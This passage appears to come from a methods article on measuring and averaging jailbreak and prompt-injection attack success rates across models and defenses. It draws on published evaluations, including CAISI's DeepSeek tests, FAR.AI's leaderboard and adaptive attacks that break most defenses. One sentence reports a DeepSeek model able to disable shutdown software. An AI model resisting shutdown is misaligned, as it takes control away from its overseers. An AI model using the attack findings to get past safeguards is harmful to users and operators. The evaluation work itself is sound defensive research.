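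Another weakness of the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the whole mean zero. This matters more for attacks than for computer benchmarks, because a program never takes zero seconds to run, but an ASR is often 0%. A defense that left the three example models at 80%, 30% and 0% would have a geometric mean ASR of zero, the best possible score, even though it did nothing for two of them.

Zeros are also a problem on the log-odds scale. If B had lowered the most robust model's ASR from 4% to 0%, the log-odds change for that model would be infinite, and so would B's average across models. Medical statisticians have the same problem when no patient in one group of a trial has the outcome under study. According to Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, most software for combining trials adds a fixed value, typically 0.5, to each count. With 0.5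 added, the fall from 4% to 0% is a log-odds change of 2.24 in a test of 100 requests and 4.44 in a test of 1,000, so B's score would depend heavily on the size of the test. Cochrane also warns that the correction usually biases results toward no difference.

The relative reduction is undefined when a model's baseline attack success rate is zero. In AnchorRep's AutoDAN results, Qwen-1.5 had a 0% attack success rate with and without the defense. The mean relative reduction is 73% without Qwen-1.5 and 58% if it is counted as no improvement. Reviewers who pool medical trials by ratios normally leave out trials with no events in either group, since they provide no information about the relative effect. Applying that rule to defenses removes the most robust models from the average.

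*Why add anything to nothing?* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2009) proposes the arcsine difference, a measure that avoids the correction. It takes the arcsine of the square root of each rate before subtracting, which works even when a rate is zero. On this scale B does better than A, with 0.17 against 0.15. But an arcsine difference of 0.17 means very little to most readers.

### How medicine handles different baselines

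Reviewers who combine clinical trials face much the same problem as researchers who average over models. They want one number for a treatment's effect, but patients' risk of dying without treatment may be high in one trial and low in another. In *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis*, Deeks (2002) asked which measure of effect varies least as this baseline risk changes. In 551 systematic reviews, risk ratios and odds ratios were on average more consistent across trials than differences in percentage points, and neither ratio was more consistent than the other. In a further 114 analyses of treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome, the absolute benefits were largest in the trials with the highest baseline risk, as one would expect if a treatment prevents a fixed fraction of bad outcomes.

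Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, found the same tendency in 64,929 analyses from Cochrane reviews. They measured the share of variation between trials that goes beyond sampling error. This share was noticeably larger for point differences than for the ratio measures in about 40% of the analyses, and noticeably smaller in 10% to 15%. They offer this only as supporting evidence, partly because other statisticians have disputed whether comparing scales this way is fair.

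How far this carries over to defenses is uncertain, because a defense may depend on something that one model has and another lacks, whereas a drug acts on human bodies in every trial. Huang and Deng's system prompt did produce more uniform relative reductions (56% to 96%) than point reductions (27 to 67 points). But AnchorRep's relative reduction under PAIR ranges from 10% to 100%, and no choice of scale would make that effect look constant. The case for summarizing an effect in one number, on any scale, weakens as the effect becomes less consistent.

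In medicine, Cochrane points out that every trial has two risk ratios, one for the event and one for its absence, and that they can give very different summaries. Researchers comparing defenses have a similar choice between reporting ASR and reporting the share of attacks that fail, which some papers call the defense success rate. In the worked example, B cut the weakest model's ASR by a quarter but doubled its share of failed attacks, from 20% to 40%. On the most robust model, B cut ASR by three quarters but raised the share of failed attacks by only 3%, from 96% to 99%. Averaged over the three models, the relative increase in failed attacks is 68% for A and 42% for B, whereas B was far ahead on relative reduction in ASR. The data are identical and both measures are relative, so which defense looks better depends only on which outcome the researchers chose to count.

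*Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* (2022) found such reversals in data on COVID-19 treatment and on bankruptcy after melanoma treatment. It also proves that if the ratio for the bad outcome and the ratio for the good outcome both show a larger benefit for the same group, then so do the difference in percentage points and the odds ratio. For Huang and Deng's prompt, the two ratios disagree. ASR fell by a larger fraction on Qwen, but the share of failed attacks rose by 65% on Llama and by 38% on Qwen. Anyone who says the prompt helped one of these models more therefore has to specify the measure.

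### Matching the scale to the question

Cochrane concludes that "no single measure is uniformly best" after considering whether each measure is consistent across studies, has workable mathematical properties, and is easy for readers to understand. It recommends combining trials using risk ratios or odds ratios, then converting the result to absolute terms at a stated baseline risk. Odds ratios are the hardest to interpret. If a defense lowers the attack success rate from 80% to 60%, the odds fall by 62.5%, and a reader who mistakes that for the relative reduction, which is 25%, will think the defense is two and a half times as effective as it is.

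For someone choosing or judging a defense, the right scale depends on what the number is for:

- **Counting harm prevented.** Percentage points are the natural unit, weighted by how many attacks each model receives. With equal traffic on the three example models, A stops 14.0 attacks in every 100 and B stops 12.7.
- **Meeting a limit.** If a company has decided that no model may exceed 5%, only the ASR with the defense matters. Both defenses fail that test on the two weaker models.
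- **Making a rare success rarer.** Relative reduction or log-odds is better. An attacker who tries one randomly chosen request after another would need 25 on average to get one past a model at 4%, and 100 at 1%. In points, that gain is smaller than a fall from 80% to 76%, which hardly slows the attacker at all.
- **Predicting the effect on an untested model.** A ratio measure usually makes more sense than points, but the predictions can differ widely.

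In the last case, B's averages give conflicting predictions. For a new model with a baseline of 10%, subtracting the average drop of 12.7 points gives an ASR below zero, while the mean relative reduction gives 5% and the mean log-odds change gives 3.6%. For a new model at 90%, the same three methods give 77%, 45% and 75%. The company can't tell from the averages which prediction to trust, and three models are too few to settle it.

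Rates predicted using log-odds always stay between 0% and 100%, which makes log-odds convenient for statistical models that estimate an effect for each target model and an overall effect together. Halving and doubling cancel out on a logarithmic scale, and Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023) note in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* that statisticians typically analyze ratio measures on such a scale.

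Researchers should choose their measure before they see the results. Cochrane advises against picking the measure that is most consistent in a particular data set, because this can make the combined estimate look more precise than it is. It suggests repeating the analysis with another measure to see whether the conclusion changes. Readers can do this in a few minutes if they have a table of per-model results.

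### AnchorRep on HarmBench

A published result for AnchorRep shows this effect. Attack success on HarmBench prompts falls from 5.3% to 2.7%, which sounds as if the defense halves the success of these attacks. Each model faced 500 attacks, 100 developed on that model and 400 on the other four. The relative reductions in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Without AnchorRep | With AnchorRep | Points | Relative reduction |
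|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 11.8% | 2.0% | 9.8 | 83% |
| Qwen-1.5 | 5.4% | 6.4% | −1.0 | −19% |
| Phi-3 | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.8 | 38% |
| Vicuna | 4.2% | 1.6% | 2.6 | 62% |
| Llama-3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 | 0% |

Successful attacks fell from 133 to 67 in total, and Mistral accounts for 49 of the 66 fewer successes, or 74%. The halving is a ratio of means, so Mistral counts the most because it has the highest baseline. The mean of the five models' relative reductions is 33%. Without Mistral, the reduction is 23% by the ratio of means and 20% by the mean of ratios.

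Wertheizer and colleagues see the tendency for more vulnerable models to show larger reductions as consistent with their account of how the defense works. But some such pattern is almost inevitable when reductions are measured in percentage points, because a model with a 0.4% baseline can't fall by more than 0.4 points. A defense that removed half of all successes on every model would also produce it, whatever its mechanism. The relative reductions would be better evidence, and they show no clear trend. From the lowest baseline to the highest, they are 0%, 62%, 38%, −19% and 83%. Most of these are based on fewer than 30 successes, so they neither support nor refute the claim.

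In the same results, AnchorRep lowered ASR by about 2.6 percentage points both for attacks developed on the target model itself (from 8.4% to 5.8%) and for attacks transferred from the other four models (from 4.5% to 1.9%). The relative reductions, however, were 31% and 58%. Since the defense mainly aims to stop transfer, the relative figures describe its strength better than the point differences do. The headline figure also slightly understates that strength because it combines the two kinds of attack.

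### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses a difference in percentage points as the key metric of its jailbreak benchmark (*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*). Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe the draft version in *AILuminate Security*. They sent each model 1,200 harmful prompts, first as written and then rewritten with a set of jailbreak tactics, and had one judge score all the responses. The metric, called the resilience gap, is the share of safe responses to the plain prompts minus the share under attack. Across 39 open-weight text models, the safe share fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, an average gap of 19.81 points.

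The name suggests that a small gap means a resilient model. But the gap can't be larger than the safe share a model starts with, so a model that complies with 90% of plain harmful requests can't have a gap above 10 points. MLCommons did not name the models it tested, but Luo and Han's results allow the same calculation for named ones, using GCG as the only attack:

| Model | Plain requests that succeed | Requests that succeed under GCG | Gap in points |
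|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% | 100% | 17 |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 40% | 18 |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 42% | 35 |

Vicuna ranks as the most resilient of the three by the gap, even though GCG succeeded on every request. A model that is already unsafe can therefore score well on this measure.

The metric can also penalize an improvement. Suppose a model gives safe responses to 60% of plain prompts and 50% of attacked ones, and its developer raises the plain figure to 90% without changing the attacked figure. The model is now safer for ordinary users and no worse under attack, but the gap between the two figures has grown from 10 points to 40.

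MLCommons' results by type of harm follow this pattern. Sexual content has the smallest gap, 6.4 points, and also the lowest safe share on plain prompts (59.3%) and under attack (52.9%). Hate has the largest gap, 25.7 points, because models refused it so reliably on plain prompts (88.9%). Under attack it still has the fourth-highest safe share of the 12 categories. Across all 12, the correlation between the plain safe share and the gap is 0.92, or 0.75 without sexual content. Some correlation is expected because the gap is calculated from the plain safe share. The low starting share also can't fully explain the small gap for sexual content, since that share could have fallen by 59 points and fell by only 6.

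Goel and colleagues report the plain and attacked results alongside the gap, treat safety and jailbreak resistance as separate properties, and say that the draft grades are not an assessment of risk. They also suggest that organizations set a maximum acceptable gap for each type of harm before releasing a model. An organization that applied this limit without also setting a minimum safe share under attack could approve Vicuna and reject Llama 2.

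The benchmark's grades use a different scale from the gap. They depend on a system's share of unsafe responses relative to a reference system's, and MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* sets the boundaries at 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% unsafe. A system that goes from 7% unsafe to 24% under attack has a gap of 17 points and drops two grades, from Very Good to Fair. One that goes from 50% to 90% has a gap of 40 points but keeps its grade, because it already had the lowest one, Poor. Goel and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, but that count doesn't show whether each of the other four withstood the attacks or was already graded Poor.

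## Weights, missing results and comparisons between groups of models

Whichever scale researchers use, they also have to decide how much each model counts in an average. Write *s*ₘ for the number of successful trials on model *m* and *n*ₘ for the number of trials. The two usual choices are

$$\text{pooled average} = \frac{\sum_m s_m}{\sum_m n_m}$$

$$\text{average of model averages} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m}{n_m}$$

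The pooled average counts all trials together, so a model with three times as many trials has three times the weight. The average of the models' success rates gives every model the same weight, however few trials it had. If an attack succeeds in 180 of 300 trials on one model and 10 of 100 on another, the pooled average is 47.5% and the average of the two rates is 35%.

The two averages are equal when every model has the same number of trials. Nguyen and colleagues used the same 50 requests on each of their three models, so their 52.7% for persuasive rewriting is both the overall rate (79 successes in 150 trials) and the mean of the three models' rates. In many tests, the number of trials differs between models, for example because researchers send fewer requests to an expensive model, lose trials to technical errors, or stop attacking a request once they have succeeded.

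Stopping an attack at its first success gives robust models more weight in the pooled success rate. Suppose an attack gets up to ten attempts at each of 100 requests and stops at the first success. It makes about 200 attempts on a weak model, where half of all attempts succeed, and about 915 on a strong model, where 2% succeed. The average of the two success rates per attempt is 26%, but the pooled rate is only 10.6% because the strong model accounts for more than four-fifths of the attempts.

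The weights also matter when researchers compare types of attack. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) tested AI agents that write and run code, using six models and two interpreters (the software that lets a model execute its code). Average ASR was 62.5% when the malicious input described code in words, 55.6% when it was an ordinary instruction and 48.4% when it was actual code. Ba and colleagues conclude that attackers can get past defenses by describing code instead of writing it. The 14.1-point gap between described and actual code supports this if all three forms of input were tested on the same mix of models, interpreters and attack methods. In a pooled average, a form of input tested more often on weak agents would look more dangerous for that reason alone. Comparing the two interpreters has the same problem if they run different models, so the paper includes a controlled comparison using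 identical models.

### Simpson's paradox

Unequal weights can reverse a comparison. In the following invented example, attack B has a higher success rate than attack A on both models, but researchers ran A mostly on the weak model and B mostly on the strong one.

| Attack | Weak model | Strong model | Pooled average | Average of model averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 of 400 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 330 of 500 (66%) | 45% |
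| B | 85 of 100 (85%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 145 of 500 (29%) | 50% |

The pooled average makes A look more than twice as effective, although B has the higher success rate against each model. This is Simpson's paradox, and it happens here because the pooled rates depend mostly on which model each attack was tested on more often.

A much smaller imbalance than the one in the table can still put A ahead of B. If *w* is the share of an attack's trials that went to the weak model, the pooled rate in percent is 10 + 70*w* for A and 15 + 70*w* for B. With the same *w* for both, B is always 5 points ahead. A overtakes B once A's *w* is more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points, higher than B's. If 54% of A's trials and 46% of B's are on the weak model, A leads by 47.8% to 47.2%. Few readers would worry about an imbalance that small, even if the paper reported it.

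Dropped trials can make a defense look effective in the same way, even if it does nothing. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time on one model and 10% on another, with or without the defense. Researchers run 250 trials on each model without the defense, for a pooled ASR of 45%. They then repeat the trials with the defense, which is so slow that 100 trials on the more vulnerable model time out. If they drop those trials, the pooled ASR falls to 36.25%, although the defense didn't change the success rate on either model.

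The remedy is to calculate a rate for each model, then average the rates using the same weights on both sides of the comparison. The weights could be equal, for example, or based on each model's share of real traffic. If B is better on every model, it will then have the better average whatever the shared weights are. With equal weights, though, a rate from 20 trials affects the average as much as a rate from 2,000. Publishing the number of trials beside each rate lets readers see when this has happened.

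### Missing results

Sometimes a model has no trials for one of the attacks. GCG, for example, needs access to a model's weights, so researchers can't run it directly on a closed model such as GPT-4o. They can develop the text that GCG adds to a prompt on an open model and then use it on the closed one, as Luo and Han did, or they can leave the result blank.

The published rates show how missing results could reverse a ranking. Across all six models, the average ASR was 54.8% for DSN and 49.7% for GCG. If GCG's results on the three closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) were missing, its average would rise to 60.7%, above DSN's, which would still include the closed models. But on the three open models, where both attacks would still have results, DSN leads by 73.3% to 60.7%.

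Counting a missing result as a failure is no better. GCG's average would then fall to 30.3%, although the transferred version of the attack succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5. A zero is justified only if the claim is about running the attack directly on the target, with no transfer allowed.

The safest way to compare two attacks is to use only the models on which researchers ran both, but this doesn't show how the attacks compare on other models. With many attacks, the only models tested against all of them may be one or two old open models. Researchers can instead publish the incomplete grid of results and compare each pair of attacks on the models that pair has in common. Because each comparison then covers different models, the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

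Blanks can also appear within a single model's results. Suppose an attack sends 100 requests to a commercial model. Twenty succeed, 30 get a refusal and 50 return an error because the provider's filter blocked them. ASR is 20% if the errors count as failed attacks and 40% if researchers drop them. An attacker would get nothing useful from those 50 requests, so 20% is the better measure of the whole product. The 40% figure may still be useful for studying how the model behaves when the filter lets a request through.

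### Related models and rows without an attack

An average can also give too much weight to one family of models. Suppose a paper tests three versions of one model, each with an ASR of 10%, and two unrelated models with ASRs of 50% and 60%. The average over all five models is 28%. If the researchers average within each family first, the result is 40%. The 28% figure is correct for those five models, but it is a poor guide to the ASR of another unrelated model.

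Related models also provide less evidence than their number suggests. By a standard formula from survey sampling, if the results of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then *M* models are worth

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when estimating an average for a wider population. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7. The correlation is rarely known for language models, but versions that share training data and safety training probably have a high one.

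The average also depends on which attacks are included. Nguyen and colleagues averaged eight attacks over three models and got a mean ASR of 68.3%, counting a response as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. When they added a ninth row for plain requests with no attack, the mean fell to 62.1%. Plain requests succeeded only 12.7% of the time, and (8 × 68.3 + 12.7) / 9 = 62.1. Under their two other judges, the extra row lowered the mean from 20.0% to 17.9% and from 26.8% to 24.7%.

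Plain requests are a useful baseline, but including them in an average over attacks makes the attacks look weaker and can make a defense look weaker too. If a defense lowers the success rates of all eight attacks by 18 points and leaves that of plain requests unchanged, the mean reduction is 18 points without plain requests and 16 with them.

### DeepSeek and the US reference models

These choices matter more when the average represents a group of models, such as those from one country. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. As NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* explains, it tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and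 gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Two of its security results drew wide attention:

- With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.
- Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

These are separate tests, although 94% happens to be about 12 times 8%. The first measures jailbreaking, and the second measures agent hijacking, another name for prompt injection.

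The jailbreaking result compares one DeepSeek model, R1-0528, with a group of four US models. NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so this choice favors DeepSeek if anything. The US group's 8% is harder to interpret without knowing how much the four models differ. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges of 5% to 12% for the US models and 95% to 100% for DeepSeek. These secondhand figures may be unreliable, because the DeepSeek range doesn't include NIST's 94%.

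If the US range is right, the weighting hardly matters. Three of the four reference models come from OpenAI, but any weighted average of rates between 5% and 12% must also fall in that range. Leaving out the weakest US model would lower a simple average of 8% to 6.7%, and leaving out the strongest would raise it to 9%. DeepSeek's most secure model would still be more than 80 points worse than the weakest US one.

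The result depends more on which jailbreak CAISI used. NIST's announcement does not explain how CAISI chose it. A model already trained against a particular jailbreak will do well on a test that uses it, and may do much worse against a new jailbreak. CAISI later reduced this problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, by trying 30 public jailbreaks and using the most effective one for each model.

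A comparison between groups can also confuse differences between models with differences in how they were run. In the 2026 assessment, CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through commercial services, with any extra filters switched on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers from their published weights. CAISI warns that testing through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Ticong is wrong that the 2025 evaluation ran all the models from local weights, because the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public. A test without the developer's filters is the relevant one for a company planning to host a model itself, but it is weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully.

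The "12 times" figure for hijacking may depend on how ratios are averaged, a problem discussed in the previous section. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI used AgentDojo, a testing framework that pairs a user's legitimate task with an attacker's malicious one in each scenario. The gap between models varies by malicious task. According to Ticong, R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the US models, a ratio of about 9. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* states that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading US model in none, so the ratio is undefined. Neither result is for R1-0528, but they show why a reader would want the rate for each task as well as the average ratio.

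DeepSeek's 2025 results don't describe Chinese models as a group. CAISI found that public hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2 and that the model refused most malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. CAISI judged it potentially more robust to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, and it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. DeepSeek's models have also changed. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, though the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

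### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI research group, estimates what it would cost to break each model instead of averaging across a group. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks by combining 67 known techniques. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on their team put together another 500. They tested these on flagship models from four companies, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

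They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one of these five domains. The cost is their estimate of what an attacker with the same tools as theirs would spend to find one by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
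| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The results for Grok 4.5 show again how much an average over attacks depends on the mix of attacks tested. Of the random combinations, 6.3% were universal, compared with 77% of the expert ones. Pooling all 1,500 combinations gives 30%, while averaging the two rates gives 42%. These figures differ only because the test included twice as many random combinations as expert ones, so neither is a better measure of Grok's security.

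An average cost would be even less useful. The two strongest models each cost at least $14,000 to break, so the mean over the four is at least $7,084. An attacker who can choose any of the four needs to spend only $58, the cost of breaking Grok, and the mean is more than 120 times that.

Timm and colleagues also decide whether a jailbreak is universal separately for each domain. A jailbreak that worked on every cyber request and nothing else would have a pooled success rate of 20% over the five domains, well below the 75% threshold, but it would be very useful to someone planning a cyberattack. The separate results also show changes that a total would hide. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did the same or worse in the other four domains.

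FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as obtaining harmful information in every domain. By the technical report's definition, however, an attack needs to succeed in only one domain, and even the expert combinations contained no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The testing took place in stages, which would make a pooled success rate misleading. Testing began with eight requests per domain for every combination. Only combinations that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and only those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. The later trials therefore mostly involved jailbreaks that had already worked, mainly on the weaker models. Pooling them with the earlier trials would overstate how well a typical combination works.

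The costs are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are a guide to relative difficulty and not real prices. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses or use its internals, partly because these were too expensive to run at this scale. This kept the set of attacks the same for every model, with no missing results, but they note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound for this kind of random search, and a different method might break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less.

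### When the weakest model matters

Suppose three models in one group have attack success rates of 5%, 10% and 75%, and three models in another group each have 20%. The means are 30% and 20%, so the second group looks safer. But a company choosing one model to deploy would do best with the 5% model from the first group. An attacker free to use any model would choose the 75% one, also from the first group, and that group's 30% mean understates how often the attack would succeed.

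A group mean is enough to rank two groups of models when their results don't overlap, as seems to be the case for DeepSeek and the US models in the 2025 jailbreaking test. If every model in one group does better than every model in the other, no choice of weights can reverse the order. Readers need the individual results when the groups' results overlap and nobody knows how much each model is used.

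Even usage shares make poor weights if attackers switch to the weakest model, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that a refused attacker will probably try several other models. Some people will give up after one refusal, so strengthening the model they use does prevent harm.

The ASR of the weakest model can still understate the risk from an attacker who tries every model. Suppose four models each have an ASR of 20%. If the same requests succeed on all four, the attacker gets 20% of requests through. If no request succeeds on more than one model, 80% get through, and if successes are independent across models, 59% do. The four rates are the same in all three cases, so researchers would have to publish which requests succeeded on which models.

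A poorly defended model also has to be capable enough to help an attacker. A small model that complies with every request for a cyberattack may produce code that doesn't work, so adding it to the models compared would raise the highest ASR without helping attackers much. FAR.AI's comparison is more relevant because it tested only flagship models, although Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

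Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak. CAISI points out that its jailbreak results for GLM-5.2 therefore give only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GLM-5.2 can do a task, the safeguards on a closed model may do little to stop an attacker with the skill and hardware to run GLM-5.2, even if the closed model has a low ASR. Safeguards on closed models therefore matter most for tasks that only those models can do.

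## The strongest attack and the best reported run

An attacker can switch methods as well as models, trying another jailbreak when one fails on a request. The success rate that matters for security is therefore that of the best available attack, which is a good reason to report a maximum. Researchers also report maximums when they run an attack or a defense in several configurations and publish the best result. When runs are noisy, the best result is partly due to luck, so it overstates how well the method will do next time.

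A paper can describe the strongest attack and the best reported run in the same words. "Up to 69% attack success" may mean that an attacker who picks the right method will succeed 69% of the time, that the luckiest of nine runs reached 69%, or some of both.

### The worst case for each request

Suppose researchers run three attacks on the same 100 requests, and the attacks succeed on 30, 20 and 10 of them. The mean ASR is 20%, and the strongest attack's ASR is 30%. The worst case per request is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. It is 30% if the two weaker attacks succeed only where the strongest does, and 60% if no two attacks succeed on the same request.

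With *A* attacks and *n* requests, let *s* equal 1 if attack *a* succeeds on request *i* and 0 if not. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\sum_{a}\text{ASR}_a \;\le\; \max_a \text{ASR}_a \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a}\, s_{a,i} \;\le\; \sum_a \text{ASR}_a$$

The four quantities are the mean, the strongest single attack, the worst case per request, and an upper limit equal to *A* times the mean. The mean and the number of attacks are therefore enough to calculate a range for the worst case, though often a wide one.

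The rule of taking the maximum for each input comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers used to list the error rate under each attack and judge the defense by the highest one. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, showed that this can greatly understate the risk. If each of *n* attacks fools the classifier on a different one of *n* images, every attack has an error rate of 1/*n*, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image will fool the classifier on all of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes the per-image rule in its checklist for testing defenses and warns that no attack is the strongest against every model.

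*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) turned the rule into a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them works, because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images. Croce and Hein also fixed the settings of all four attacks for every model and data set, so researchers can't try several settings and pick among the results. AutoAttack was still a popular benchmark in 2026, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

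The worst case per request assumes a strong attacker who can try everything before committing to an attack. Goodfellow noted that a real attacker may be unable to do this, for instance because time is short or because the service bans accounts that seem to be probing it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a prompt injection attacker with a different limit. This attacker plants one piece of text, such as a hotel review, without knowing what the user will ask the agent to do. *AutoDojo* therefore scores each text on all the user requests that lead the agent to read it. The best single text is the right measure for such an attacker, and a worst case that allowed a different text for each user request would be too pessimistic.

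Testing a defense against an additional attack can raise its worst-case attack success rate but never lower it. A defense tested against three attacks therefore tends to look better than the same defense tested against 30, so the worst-case rate means little without the list of attacks.

### Six attacks behind an average of 2.92%

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RETA, a defense that trains agents to check that each action follows from the user's own task. The paper reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.92% for Qwen3-4B over six adaptive attacks.

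That average could come from one attack succeeding 17.5% of the time and five never succeeding, since 17.5 divided by 6 is 2.92. With 40 test cases per attack, this would mean seven successes for one attack and none for the others. An attacker who knew which attack to use would then succeed at six times the average rate.

He and colleagues rule this out in their abstract and add that every attack's success rate stayed below 10%. They also publish the rates, which the table gives in percent alongside three other rows from the same tests. Sandwiching (called Sandwich earlier) repeats the user's request, and MetaSecAlign trains the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text.

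| Model and defense | TAP | Strategy | Genetic Search | AutoInject | RL-Hammer | PISmith | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 25.0 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Sandwiching | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaSecAlign | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

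RETA's real results on Qwen3-4B also add up to seven successes, spread over four attacks. The strongest attack succeeded on three of the 40 requests. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded is therefore between 7.5%, if the other four successes fell on the same three requests, and 17.5%, if all seven fell on different ones. Narrowing this range requires the results for each request, not only the published rates for each attack.

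The other two rows show that the choice of summary can change a ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B, MetaSecAlign has the lower mean, but its highest rate is twice that of Sandwiching. The difference between the highest rates is four cases, which could be due to chance. The worst case per request could favor either defense, because it lies between 20% and 30% for MetaSecAlign and between 10% and 42.5% for Sandwiching.

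The highest of several noisy rates tends to overstate the true rate. If all six attacks truly succeeded 3% of the time against RETA, the highest of six rates measured on 40 cases each would still average between 6% and 7%, assuming independence. The 7.5% rate against RETA is therefore weak evidence on its own that Genetic Search is stronger than the other attacks. The full results are better evidence, because Genetic Search had the highest rate, or tied for it, against every defense and against no defense on both models, which is very unlikely to happen by luck.

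### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The highest success rate among a list of attacks is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and that bound can be very low if every attack on the list predates the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defense, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues chose the method that seemed most likely to work, then tuned it against that defense with a large amount of computing power. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

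The attack success rate (ASR) against two prompt-based defenses, Spotlighting and Sandwiching, rose from as low as 1% under a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, it rose from a reported 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters tested, still let 71% of attacks through. Against MELON, which runs the agent a second time to check for injected instructions, ASR was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

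Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defenses. On a selected subset of the tests, one automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The human figure counts a success by any participant, so it shows that a successful attack existed in every case the search missed, but not that a typical participant did better than the search. Nasr and colleagues caution against comparing their figures across defenses, because they followed each original paper's test procedure.

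Fixed attacks can also rank defenses in the wrong order. Shah and colleagues compared their two training methods on GPT-OSS-20B. On one benchmark of fixed attacks, the method that trains the model's output did better, with an ASR of 4.4% against 29.6% for the method that trains its internal activations. Against an attacker trained on each defended model, the order reversed, with 57.4% for the output method and 37.0% for the activation method. The adaptive test used a different benchmark, so the change of attacker may not explain the whole reversal.

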